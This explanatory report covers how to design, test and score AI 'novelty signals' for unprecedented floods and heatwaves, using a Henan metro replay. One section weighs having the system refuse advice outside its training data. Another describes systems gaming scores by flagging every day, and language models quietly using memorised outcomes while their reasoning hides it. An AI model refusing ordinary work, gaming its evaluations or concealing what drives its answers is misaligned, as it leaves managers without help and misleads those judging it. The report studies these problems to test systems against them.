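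Experiments on other kinds of alarm have also had mixed results. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites research in which frequent false alarms made operators slower to respond and less likely to respond at all. In a decision experiment reported in *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025), farmers who received probabilistic forecasts revised their beliefs about the forecasts' accuracy after false alarms. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. None of these experiments involved a warning that people might receive once in a decade.

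How a service presents its alarms may matter as much as how often they are wrong. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* argues that compliance falls most when people see alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings. It also notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although no eruption followed, while failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and elsewhere drew lasting criticism.

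A novelty signal has an advantage here because part of it, such as "the forecast is above the city's record", can remain true even if the rain misses the city. Afterwards the service can report what fell, what it had forecast and why the precaution was due at 5 percent. It should also keep technical flags away from the public. Residents don't need to know that an input lies outside a model's training data on a day with no threat of flooding, and several such messages could make a real flood warning less effective.

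### Too much trust

The opposite problem, relying on the system too much, develops when it is usually right. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites evidence that operators rely more on automation when they trust it highly. The driving study mentions an experiment in which drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable alarm suffered less when it missed a critical event than drivers whose alarm had been perfect until then. After years of good forecasts, an emergency manager would be like the drivers with the perfect alarm.

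The risk of over-relying on a novelty signal is greatest on days when it does not appear. A green light marked "conditions normal" would encourage managers to stop checking, even though the detector may have missed something. A safer display would show "no match to the three conditions this detector checks" and list those conditions. The display should look different when the detector has not run.

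Managers can also protect their own judgement. Before opening the AI briefing, the duty officer could write down an assessment based on the gauges, the physics-based forecast and staff reports. This takes a few minutes and makes any disagreement with the AI forecast visible. When the AI forecast is good, the officer would also have an independent reason to act on it.

### Refuse to advise, or give a cautious default?

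Some designers would have the system withhold its recommendation when conditions fall outside its training data. Any advice would then rest on a probability that nobody can check, and fluent wording could hide this. A refusal makes the manager call a forecaster, which works against over-reliance and makes clear who is responsible. There may also be no action that is cautious against every hazard. *Hurricane Harvey*, a conference presentation, describes four to six days in southeast Texas of overlapping threats with contradictory safety messages. The lowest floor is the safest place in a tornado but the worst in a flood. A system that recommended evacuation by default could also repeat what happened in the Hurricane Rita evacuation.

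But the manager still has to decide when the system refuses to give advice. Trains keep running until someone stops them, so in practice a refusal has the same effect as advice to carry on. The refusal would also come when a local office with one or two staff had the least time to find another adviser. And much of the system's information would still be valid, including the old record, the latest gauge readings and the physics-based forecast.

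A cautious default avoids leaving managers without an answer, but it has drawbacks. People may come to treat it as a considered recommendation. If it appears often, it will produce false alarms that reduce trust. Someone also has to choose it in advance for a particular hazard, and the next event may be a different kind.

The best compromise is to withhold the single probability and the recommendation based on it, but still give the measurements, the range and the independent forecasts. Cheap, reversible precautions, such as staffing a control centre, can start by default. A named person should still decide whether to evacuate a city, because both a needless evacuation and a failure to evacuate can kill people.

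Stopping the trains lies between these. Under the sample message, the director has until 05:00 to decide, and the trains stop if no decision comes. This protects passengers when the people in charge can't be reached, as happened with Zhengzhou's leaders. If the default closed the line six times a year, it would cost $6 million and would have to prevent a $20 million loss in about three years out of ten to break even. The default should therefore apply only when the novelty signal coincides with a forecast of dangerous rain, and the city should review it every year against the closures it caused.

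## Where can test cases come from if the event has never happened?

A city that plans to stop its trains when a novelty signal appears needs to test the signal before the first storm that should trigger it. Test designers can leave real events out of a system's training data, create artificial events, replay past disasters or run exercises with the people who will read the signal.

### Hiding real events from the system

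Sun and colleagues withheld a whole class of events, strong tropical cyclones, from FourCastNet's training data and then tested its forecasts. To test a novelty detector the same way, developers also have to build the detector and set its alarm threshold using only the reduced data. Otherwise the detector will have been built with the storms it is supposed to flag as unfamiliar.

The signal should then appear for a Category 5 storm only with the reduced model, and should not appear for a Category 1 storm with either model. The weaker storms are needed to check for false alarms, because a detector that always goes off would also catch every hidden event.

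Developers can create test cases by leaving a region out of the training data. For example, they can train a flood model without any catchments from one mountain range and then test it there, which simulates using it in a country without river gauges. The model may still forecast well by applying what it learned elsewhere, and in that case a signal that marks every forecast there as unreliable would be wrong.

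Withholding events based on a single variable can leave extremes in the training data. A limit on peak rainfall, for example, would miss a storm of moderate intensity that lasts four days. Tsao and colleagues therefore used both duration and peak intensity to choose which storms to withhold from their rainfall generator, StormGen. They fixed the cut-off before generating any storms, so they could not adjust it to make the results look better. For tests of a novelty signal, someone outside the development team should choose which events to withhold, because developers who know that strong cyclones are missing could simply build an alarm for low pressure.

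The main weakness is that the tested model is not the operational one, which was trained on all the available data. A good result shows that the detection method can find a known gap in the training data, but the operational model has different gaps. Retraining a large model is also expensive.

### Changing the weather until it becomes extreme

Researchers can create test cases for events that have never happened by starting from a real day and searching for small changes that would have led to a disaster. Hakim and Agrawal did this with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and hit Nova Scotia. They looked for changes that would have made Fiona turn west into the US East Coast, as Sandy did in 2012.

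They used NeuralGCM, a hybrid of a physics-based model and a neural network. Its software can calculate how a tiny change to each starting value would alter the forecast. The researchers gave each forecast a penalty score, which in simplified form is

J = (z − g)² + α · (change to the starting temperatures)² + β · (change in the first hour)²

Here z is the forecast height of a pressure surface near the point where Sandy came ashore, and g is a very low target height, which corresponds to a deep storm. The second term keeps the starting state close to the real weather, and the third suppresses noise that would otherwise build up in it. The computer changes every starting value slightly in the direction that lowers J, runs the forecast again and repeats this 1,000 times. This method, gradient descent, is also used to train neural networks.

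Without changes, the model's two-day forecast put Fiona near Nova Scotia with a central pressure of 976 hPa. With the changes, the storm turned west and reached 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The same procedure turned four other hurricanes into storms of 922 to 936 hPa near the same place. Most of the effect on Fiona came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough in the jet stream that merged with the hurricane.

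The result depends on how heavily the researchers penalise changes to the starting conditions. A penalty five times as large produced a storm with a central pressure of about 940 hPa, and no penalty produced one of 896 hPa. They also tried 1,000 random changes of similar average size, and none produced anything like the altered storm. The method finds events that the model can produce but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

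*Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025) had already applied the approach to the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. The altered heatwave was up to 3.7 °C more intense than the most extreme member of a 75-member ensemble. The largest change to the starting temperature was about 5 °C, which is not small, although the ensemble's own variations reached 7.6 °C.

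To use such an event as a test, a service would feed the altered starting state to its AI model and detector. It would also need a control, because the detector might react to artificial patterns left by the search instead of to the weather. For the control, the service could use the same procedure to steer another storm towards an ordinary outcome, with changes of the same size. If the detector flags that storm too, it is probably responding to those artificial patterns.

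### Sampling rare events with a known probability

Rare-event sampling can estimate the missing probability. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) looked for extreme week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest. They ran 400 simulations of one summer month with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model. After the simulations had drifted apart for about two weeks, an AI emulator trained on PlaSim forecast how hot each would become. The algorithm copied the simulations with the hottest forecasts, changing each copy slightly so that the copies would diverge, and stopped the others. It repeated this every five days.

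Each simulation has a weight that corrects for the copying. Suppose 40 of the final 400 contain an extreme heatwave, and copying has made each of them a hundred times as common as it should be. Each then has a weight of 0.01, and the estimated probability is 40 × 0.01 / 400, or one in 1,000.

The estimates agreed with 50,000 simulated summers run without any selection, even for the rarest heatwaves. The method produced examples of events with a return period of 10,000 years using less than a hundredth of the usual computation. On its own, the AI emulator gave wrong return periods even for heatwaves expected every few decades. But it ranked the simulations well enough to guide the physics-based model, which simulated the weather.

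The probabilities are correct only for PlaSim's climate. Lancelin and colleagues chose PlaSim because it needs little enough computing power for the results to be checked, and they did not examine how well its extremes match real ones. A service could apply the method to a better model, but simulating a cloudburst over one city would need a much finer grid than simulating a heatwave over France.

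### Generating the rain directly

Rain is the only changing input a flood model needs, so its test cases can be made of rainfall alone. StormGen takes a few hours of observed rainfall and a description of the desired storm, and produces hourly rainfall maps on a 3-kilometre grid. After training without the 96 most extreme storm periods, it generated 32 continuations for each of them. In a typical case, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the duration and the peak intensity of the withheld storm.

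StormGen generated 64 continuations of Hurricane Harvey from a single hour of rain. Their median rainfall over two watersheds north of central Houston was 268 millimetres in 24 hours, and one in ten exceeded about 460. The median was 60 percent above the reference value of 168 millimetres, which comes from one-hour forecasts by a weather model, not from rain gauges.

A test set needs storms with different patterns as well as different totals. Tsao and colleagues scaled 39 past rainfall patterns to the same total, 429 millimetres in a day, and ran them through a simple flood model. The middle 80 percent of peak flows ranged from about 4,100 to 10,100 cubic metres per second. It is less clear how much StormGen adds to such a collection, because the experiment on filling gaps in a short record used altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output.

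Other generators work backwards from the disaster. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) fixed the final weather map and had an AI model generate 1,000 versions of the preceding 66 hours. When they fixed Hurricane Ian's arrival in South Carolina in 2022, 848 of the generated storms struck Florida first, as Ian did, and 99 missed it. These varied tracks could test whether a signal gives different cities enough warning. But for the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, all 1,000 histories started warmer than the real one and stayed warm, while the real heat built up quickly. The generated heatwaves would have been easier to detect, because the anomaly was present from the first map.

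### How does anyone know the event is possible?

A generator can produce an impossible event with no sign that anything is wrong. When Lin and colleagues asked their model to connect the Texas heatwave of August 2011 with the Texas freeze of February 2021 in 66 hours, it produced the sequence. Even in the realistic cases, the winds became too weak for the pressure pattern as the sequence moved away from the fixed map.

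Checking the relationships between variables can expose such faults. *ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines 25 measures, including how air rotates, where moisture collects and how warm a cyclone's core is. For one typhoon, two forecasts had errors within 10 percent of each other on all 15 variables compared, but their physics scores differed by 9.5 points out of 100. These scores measure agreement with ERA5, so they can't be used for an invented storm, which ERA5 doesn't contain. A test designer could instead calculate the measures for many real extremes and check whether the invented storm's values fall within their range. Requiring perfect balance would be wrong, because real storms depart from it too.

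Researchers can also compare a test case's ingredients with observations. In the altered Fiona forecast, the air in the trough cooled to −22 °C about 5.5 kilometres up. That is colder than any reading for that date and hour at two nearby weather-balloon stations, whose records go back to the early 1960s, but one of the stations has recorded −23 °C two days earlier in September. Hakim and Agrawal conclude that the trough is near the limit of what has been observed.

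The most demanding check is to run the starting state through a different model with a finer grid, preferably a physics-based one. Finer versions of NeuralGCM kept the altered Fiona in nearly the same place, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa. But these versions belong to the same family of models, and even the finest cannot resolve a hurricane's core. The original forecast underestimated the real Fiona's strength by more than 40 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal, Whittaker and Di Luca, and Lin and colleagues call for checks in conventional models.

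Passing these checks doesn't prove that the atmosphere could produce the event. But a very strict check would reject the cases most needed for testing, just as the curve fitted before 2021 ruled out the Pacific Northwest heatwave. Designers should report which checks each case passed and give more weight to results from the real hidden events. Impossible sequences are still useful for separately testing whether the system reports faulty data rather than unprecedented weather.

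### Replaying a past disaster

A replay gives the system the forecasts, measurements and messages from a past disaster in the order people received them. Unlike a generated storm, it includes the confusion of the real event, such as contradictory forecasts and late reports. The designers pause the replay at each hour and save the system's output before releasing the next batch of information.

A forecast is usually labeled with the time the model run started, but the results arrive later. In a comparison of rainfall probabilities, Tsao and colleagues therefore counted a forecast as available only if the archive held it by the decision time. A replay should exclude reanalysis, which includes observations made after the moment it describes. The AI weather model's training data must also end before the event. The training data for Canada's GEML run to 2021, so they may include the Henan storm.

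The problem is harder for language models, because most have read about the disaster. Telling them to ignore what they know only partly works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did much better on questions whose answers they could have seen in training, and the instruction removed only 48 percent of that advantage. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning kept a larger advantage than the others, although 98.8 percent of their written reasoning contained no facts from 2023 or later, so reading the reasoning is a poor way to tell whether a model remembered the outcome.

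Even a partial memory can raise a score a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the contaminated forecast as a mixture:

P = (1 − w) · honest forecast + w · outcome

Suppose an honest adviser would have given a 2 percent chance of more than 400 millimetres in Zhengzhou. The outcome counts as 1, so the adviser's squared error is 0.96. If memory supplies half the model's forecast (w = 0.5), the forecast rises to 51 percent and the error drops to 0.24, which is three quarters of the possible gain. In this formula the gain is largest for events that surprised people and then received heavy coverage, which describes Henan well.

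### Remedies and their limits

The cleanest remedy is a language model whose training text ends before the July 2021 flood. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides twelve models with yearly cut-offs from 2013 to 2024, eight of them before the flood. At 1.3 billion parameters each, they are far too small to stand in for a current adviser. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) offers a model trained only on text up to 1999, and also acknowledges that the time limit reduces performance.

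An old model can still serve as a control if the test covers many disasters. Suppose a current model's average error is 0.10 on events before its cut-off and 0.20 on later ones, while an older model that saw none of them scores 0.18 and 0.22. The later events were harder for the older model by 0.04, so the remaining 0.06 of the current model's 0.10 gap is probably due to memory. Zhang and Stadie warn that a control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge will make the memory effect look too large. Leaving out the control is worse, because when they compared older and newer questions without one, four of five models looked contaminated, although none could have seen the answers.

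Disguising the location of a past event takes less work. But even if Zhengzhou is renamed "City A", an inland Chinese city with a flooded metro and 201.9 millimetres of rain in an hour is still easy to recognise. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) cites work in which hiding names failed to stop models from recalling economic data. Removing more details can also remove information the adviser needs, such as the hills west of the city. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that anonymising questions sometimes made them unanswerable and sometimes improved the answers by chance.

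Altering the numbers from a real flood is more revealing, because the outcome the model may have memorized no longer fits the case. If the altered rainfall is ordinary and the model still recommends a shutdown, it may be reproducing its training data on the real flood. The designers have to change the rainfall, river levels and staff reports together, or the model may respond to contradictions between them.

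An adviser that can search the web needs a frozen set of documents for testing. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) tested date-limited search on questions that no model could have answered from training. Facts from after the date limit still made up 17 to 18.5 percent of the reasoning behind the predictions, weighted by influence, because web pages have unreliable dates and people edit them later. Checking the date of each claim cut the share to between 2.7 and 4.2 percent.

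Testing on current weather avoids the problem. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic figures by collecting predictions before the official release. A weather service could run its signal silently for a year and store every output. In a country with thousands of stations, some would probably break their records, though an event beyond the global training data might not occur for years.

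### Exercises with managers

A signal can pass all these tests without changing anyone's decision. No published trial seems to compare emergency managers' decisions with and without a novelty signal. The closest work is on simulators. *WhatIf* (2026) lets policymakers intervene in a simulated evacuation of a university graduation, with more than 12,000 artificial people whose choices come from a language model. It could show what happens when an evacuation order comes late, but its findings come from that one setting.

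For a trial, the organisers would randomly assign teams to receive the same briefing with or without the signal. Each team would work through several storms, most of them ordinary, and the organisers would record when it called a forecaster, staffed the control centre or stopped the trains. They should penalise every closure, because people in an exercise expect a disaster and would otherwise shut everything. The managers may also have read about Henan, so the organisers should disguise the case for them too.

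Small trials can detect only very large effects. Suppose 7 of 10 teams with the signal stop the trains in time, compared with 3 of 10 without it. If the signal made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time.

### A test built on Henan

The replay would begin on 17 July 2021 and end at midnight on 20 July. The system would start with the station's record of 189.4 millimetres, the higher totals from nearby stations, and the provincial record of 1,062 millimetres from 1975. It would then receive each forecast when forecasters did, including the official 150 millimetres and the regional run of more than 400, along with hourly gauge readings, alerts and reports from the metro. The AI weather model's training data, the detector's threshold and the searchable documents would all stop at the end of 2020.

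The signal should stay off on 17 and 18 July, when the forecasts did not yet support it. It must appear by 06:00 on 20 July, before the morning commute and seven hours before the deadliest period in the hill cities began. The designers should first check in the archive that the regional run had arrived by then, because otherwise the deadline would be unfair. A second message, about the metro, is due within 15 minutes of the first reports of leaks at 16:00, while there is still plenty of time to hold the Line 5 train.

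The altered versions show whether the system is responding to the evidence:

| Version | What changes | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | Signal by 06:00 |
| Disguised | Names, dates and small details | Same as the original |
| Missed city | After 06:00, the gauges show that the storm has passed to the west | Signal by 06:00, then lower the warning |
| No warning run | The regional run predicts 120 mm | No signal until other evidence arrives |
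| Higher old record | The city once had 450 mm in a day | Report that the forecast is below the local record |
| Ordinary storm | Forecasts and gauges from an earlier July | No signal |

The version without the warning run is the best check for whether a language model has memorized the event. If the model warns of unprecedented rain that night with the main evidence removed, it is either recalling 2021 or overreacting to heavy rain in general. The ordinary storm helps to tell these apart, because a model that overreacts would probably warn about that storm too.

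The designers should keep the altered versions private. Once they are online, the next generation of language models may train on them.

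## How should the signal be scored, and what would count as passing?

The Henan replay can show whether a novelty signal would have appeared in time for one storm. Before a city lets the signal stop its trains, it also needs to know how often the signal misses such storms and how often it gives a false alarm. Both rates are hard to measure because such storms are rare.

### What to measure

Suppose an unprecedented event hits a city on one day in 2,000, or about once every five and a half years. A signal that never appears would be correct on 99.95 percent of days, while one that catches 90 percent of the events but wrongly appears on 1 percent of other days would be correct on only 99.0 percent. Because the useless signal has the higher overall accuracy, testers should instead report the share of events caught and the number of times a year the signal appears wrongly.

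An event should count as caught only if the flag comes while there is still time to act. If the metro director must decide by 05:00, a flag at 06:00 is a miss for that decision, even if the water arrives in the late afternoon. Suppose a signal flags nine out of ten floods before the water arrives, six of them by 05:00 and three 48 hours ahead. It catches 90 percent of floods for someone holding a train at a station, 60 percent for the metro director and 30 percent for someone planning an evacuation.

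The flag also has to stay on as the event approaches. In *Evaluating AI Weather Models for Crisis Detection*, Huang (2026) followed AI rain forecasts for four disasters in 2024 and found that the warning sometimes weakened or wavered as the storm approached. If a flag appears ten days ahead, vanishes and returns an hour before the flood, testers should credit the signal with one hour of warning. They should base that figure on when the flag appears in the briefing the manager reads, because a language model may have dropped a flag that the detector raised.

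Flagging a forecast as less trustworthy implies that forecast errors are larger on flagged days. A risk-coverage curve tests this. Testers rank past forecasts by how familiar the conditions were, keep a share of the most familiar ones (the coverage) and calculate the average error of those they keep (the risk). Suppose the average rainfall error is 6 millimetres over all days and 5 millimetres after testers use the signal to remove the least familiar 5 percent. The removed forecasts then had an average error of 25 millimetres. Removing 5 percent of days at random would have left the average at about 6. If removing the 5 percent with the largest errors would have lowered it to 4, the signal achieved half of the possible gain.

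Rain forecasts usually have larger errors on wet days, so a signal could get a good curve just by flagging heavy rain. Testers should compare the signal with a simple rule that ranks days by the amount of rain forecast. The curve also penalises a correct flag on a good forecast, such as those for the Dubai storm. The curve therefore tests whether to distrust the forecast, and a claim that a forecast exceeds the city's record needs a separate check against the station data.

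The remaining measure is whether managers decide better with the signal. The organisers of an exercise can add up the cost of each team's closures and flood losses. But disasters are far more common in exercises than in real life. If a quarter of the cases were unprecedented, 97 percent of the flags from the signal described above would be right, and a team that acted on every flag would do very well. The organisers should weight the ordinary cases to match their real frequency before comparing costs.

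### Why most flags will be false

In 2,000 days, that signal gives on average 0.9 correct flags and 20 false ones. Only about 4 percent of its flags are right, and the city gets three to four false flags a year. False flags outnumber correct ones because the signal wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary days, and there are 1,999 ordinary days for every unprecedented one.

A second check can remove many of these false flags. Suppose a forecaster looks at the regional model and the rain gauges after each flag, confirms 90 percent of the real events and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the false flags. The table shows the effect for the metro from the earlier example, where a closure costs $1 million and prevents a $20 million loss. In this calculation, every unprecedented event would flood the rail yard and nothing else would.

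| Rule | Events caught | False flags a year | Flags that are right | Cost per 2,000 days if every flag stops the trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, trains always run | none | none | – | $20.0 million |
| One detector | 90 percent | 3.7 | 4 percent | $22.9 million |
| Detector, then the forecaster's check | 81 percent | 0.4 | 29 percent | $6.6 million |
| The same, but the check passes half of the false flags | 81 percent | 1.8 | 7.5 percent | $14.6 million |
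| Either of two independent detectors | 99 percent | 7.3 | 2 percent | $41.0 million |

Stopping the trains on every flag from the single detector would cost more than having no signal, but the same flags are good enough for cheaper steps. Sending a crew to the yard was worthwhile at a flood probability of 0.5 percent, well below 4 percent. The city could therefore send the crew and alert the forecaster at the first flag, and notify the metro director only when a flag is confirmed.

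The benefit depends on how independent the check is. Two detectors built on ERA5 may both flag the same harmless days, and a forecaster who has just seen a flag may be inclined to agree with it. Testers should measure how many false flags pass the check rather than multiply the two false-flag rates, which assumes that the errors are unrelated. A two-hour check on a flag that arrives at 04:00 would also finish too late for the 05:00 decision.

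Some scores designed for rare events hide the problem of false flags. Huang uses the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) to judge whether a forecast would have triggered a warning. If H is the share of events caught and F is the share of other days wrongly flagged, then

SEDI = [ln F − ln H − ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)] / [ln F + ln H + ln(1 − F) + ln(1 − H)]

The index approaches 1 for a perfect warning. The single detector scores 0.97, and adding the forecaster's check lowers the score to 0.95, although flags become about seven times as likely to be right. Because the index does not depend on how rare the event is, it is useful for comparing detectors across places with different climates, but a manager cannot use it to estimate how often to expect a false flag.

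### What a perfect score on 28 cases proves

In the tests by Van Velthoven and colleagues, only 28 cases of heat went beyond the old record by two standard deviations. Suppose a signal flagged all 28. If its true miss rate is m and the cases are independent, the probability of a perfect score on n cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10 percent and 28 cases, this is about 5 percent. A perfect score therefore still allows a true miss rate of about 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. In general, the highest miss rate still compatible with no misses is

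m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger samples this is roughly 3/n. A single miss in the 28 cases would raise the limit to about 16 percent.

But several of the 28 cases may belong to the same heatwave, and a detector that flags it in one grid cell will probably flag it in the next. If the 28 cases came from five weather systems, and the detector gave the same result throughout each system, the effective sample would be five. The true miss rate could then be as high as 45 percent. Testers should report both numbers, since the truth probably lies between them.

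To show that the signal misses fewer than 5 percent of events, testers need 59 independent events without a miss. A city with one event every five and a half years would take more than three centuries to collect that many. Testers therefore have to pool events from different cities, count each storm only once, and add events that they withheld from the training data or generated.

False flags are much quicker to measure. If the signal runs silently for a year and raises four, the true average could be from about one to ten a year. If it raises 36 when run on ten years of archived forecasts, the range narrows to between 2.5 and 5 a year. These ranges also assume that false flags are independent of each other, but a wet summer may produce several in a row.

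### How a system can game the score

A system that flags every day would get full marks on a test set made up only of disasters. Testers therefore also have to count false flags on ordinary days and decide how much each one should lower the score.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* shows how much that choice can affect the result. One of the scores it examines, a threshold-weighted squared error, penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss when the forecast and the outcome lie equally far on opposite sides of the threshold. If the threshold is a record of 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C receives a penalty of one point, while a forecast of 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C receives three. But for the metro, a missed flood costs 20 times as much as a needless closure, so a developer who tuned the signal to that score would make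 it warn too rarely.

Evaluators can also game the test more subtly, by waiting until after the event to decide what counts as unprecedented. After the April 2024 storm over the United Arab Emirates, they could have reported either a success or a failure, depending on the definition they chose. Sun and colleagues measured average rainfall in a 100-kilometre box in ERA5 and found that GraphCast and AIFS forecast the storm well five days ahead. Huang compared the highest single values on a 25-kilometre grid, using a satellite rainfall dataset corrected with gauges, for three AI models that included GraphCast and AIFS. Three days ahead, the best of the three predicted only 12.5 percent of the observed peak, while the US physics-based model predicted 80 percent.

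Testers can prevent this by publishing their definitions before they see any outcomes. They need to fix the quantity, the area, the dataset, the old record and the hours within which a flag counts. Van Velthoven and colleagues took their record thresholds from 1979 to 2021 data and then scored every eligible case in 2022, so exaggerating would not have improved a forecast's score on average.

To score a novelty signal, however, each system needs its own list of days outside its training data, not just a shared list of local records. One of the AI ensembles in that comparison had trained on data up to 2018 and another on data up to 2021, so a storm in 2020 could be outside the first ensemble's training data but within the second's.

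Leaving out difficult cases where a system produces no output can also inflate its score. Wang and colleagues prevented this in ExtremePhysBench by fixing 820 events in advance and recording missing forecast values as invalid. A novelty test should likewise record a miss when a detector fails to run during an unprecedented storm.

Developers can train directly on a published score even when the rules are fixed. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns that many AI systems use verification scores in training, so the choice of score can change how a model behaves. Besides the familiar problem of overly smooth forecasts, some scores lead models to forecast too much rain. Keeping some test events secret helps, as does reporting several measures that are hard to satisfy together.

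### What benchmarks, guidance and laws require

None of the benchmarks, guidance or laws described here requires a test of a novelty signal. They cover forecast quality, the honesty of the comparison and the provider's duties.

The closest shared benchmark is *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026), which covers heatwaves, freezes, severe thunderstorm days, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers from 2020 to 2024. It scores forecasts against direct observations where possible and includes practical measures, such as how many days ahead a model predicts a heatwave. For heat, cold and thunderstorms, it also includes marginal days to identify models that overpredict extremes. On the marginal thunderstorm days, the AI models generally predicted too much severe weather.

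Those marginal days would be just as useful for counting false flags. But the benchmark's first version scores only deterministic forecasts and doesn't yet include flooding, which is a planned addition. McGovern and colleagues chose recent years because developers often leave them out of training, though they acknowledge that some newer models train on the whole ERA5 archive. A famous heatwave in the benchmark would be in such a model's training data, so a novelty signal should perhaps not flag it.

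Wang and colleagues compared five extreme-weather benchmarks, including their own and Extreme Weather Bench. These test whether models predict the right values, storm tracks or physical structure, or whether they can recognise severe-weather threats on a map. None tests whether a system can detect that a case lies outside its training data. Messori and colleagues come closer in their review, where they recommend reporting results separately for extremes within the training range and beyond it. Benchmark designers could score a novelty signal by how accurately it sorts cases into those two groups.

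International guidance is still being developed. More than 200 experts met in October 2025 to discuss how to verify AI forecasts, and WMO reports that this led to a coordinated plan for testing AI and physics-based models in the same way. The plan covers extremes, physical consistency and neglected regions such as Africa, and aims to keep training and test data separate. WMO intends the work to support future verification standards. The workshop also called for tools that detect unrealistic model output, but a realistic forecast can still be far too mild. NCAR, the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, says a comprehensive evaluation includes performance in novel conditions. That tests how well the forecast performs, but not whether the system warns its users. WMO's *Forecasting the Future* calls for thorough testing of AI advisers that combine forecasts with language models.

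China has gone further than most countries by regulating AI weather services directly. Its rules took effect on 1 June 2025, and Liu describes them in *Measures for AI meteorological application services of China promulgated* as the first of their kind among WMO members. They require providers to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and label AI-generated content. In *AI + Meteorology*, a presentation for the China Meteorological Administration, Pan (2025) explains that disaster forecasting counts as high-risk and requires strict compliance, while a weather app for tourists gets lighter supervision. Three months after the rules took effect, Pan listed a quality inspection system for AI applications among the things China still needed to build.

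An expert panel's October 2026 approval of China's Fengqing AI ensemble for operational use shows what reviewers look at in practice. 赵 (2026), in *“风清”AI全球短中期集合天气预报系统，过审！*, reports tests on data from January 2025 to August 2026, in which the ensemble's forecasts of the large-scale pattern stayed useful for 11 days. The ensemble also did well on CRPS and on the match between its spread and its errors. These are sensible requirements for an ensemble, but they average over mostly ordinary weather, and the reported results include no separate score for record-breaking events.

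The EU AI Act classifies systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and safety components in the operation of road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that decides which flooded streets rescuers reach first would therefore be high-risk, and software that closes a road tunnel might be. Weather and flood forecasting are not on the list, so a model that only forecasts rain would normally fall outside the high-risk class. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and probability thresholds defined in advance, and must enable the people overseeing them to notice anomalies and unexpected performance. A novelty signal could help a provider meet the oversight duty, but the Act does not specifically require one.

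### A pass mark for the metro

Nobody else has set a standard, so a city has to choose its own. The same signal can pass for one action and fail for another. A reasonable rule is that acting on the signal must cost less than the city's current practice, even when the miss and false-flag rates are at the high ends of their ranges.

Suppose the detector and the forecaster's check together missed nothing in tests on cases from only five weather systems, and gave four false flags in ten years of archived forecasts. The true miss rate could then be 45 percent, and the true false-flag rate could be about one a year. At those rates, stopping the trains on every confirmed flag would cost about $15 million per 2,000 days. The signal passes because this is less than the $20 million lost by always running the trains. The single detector fails even if it never misses, because its false flags alone cost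 $20 million.

The result also depends on how often unprecedented events happen, which the city knows only roughly. Stopping the trains saves money only if an event comes at least once every ten years or so at the unfavourable rates, or about once every 42 years at the rates in the table. For rarer events, the city could still use the signal to send the crew. At the table's rates, sending the crew on a confirmed flag would be worthwhile even for an event expected once in 400 years.

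The signal should also outperform the simplest alternative, an alarm that goes off whenever any available forecast exceeds the local record. If the signal catches no more events in time and gives as many false alarms, the city should use the simple alarm, which managers can check for themselves.

A pass should last only until the weather service retrains its model. Retraining on newer data brings some storms into the training record that were previously outside it, so the service has to recalculate the detector's threshold, draw up a new list of test events and run the test again before it lets the signal stop a train.
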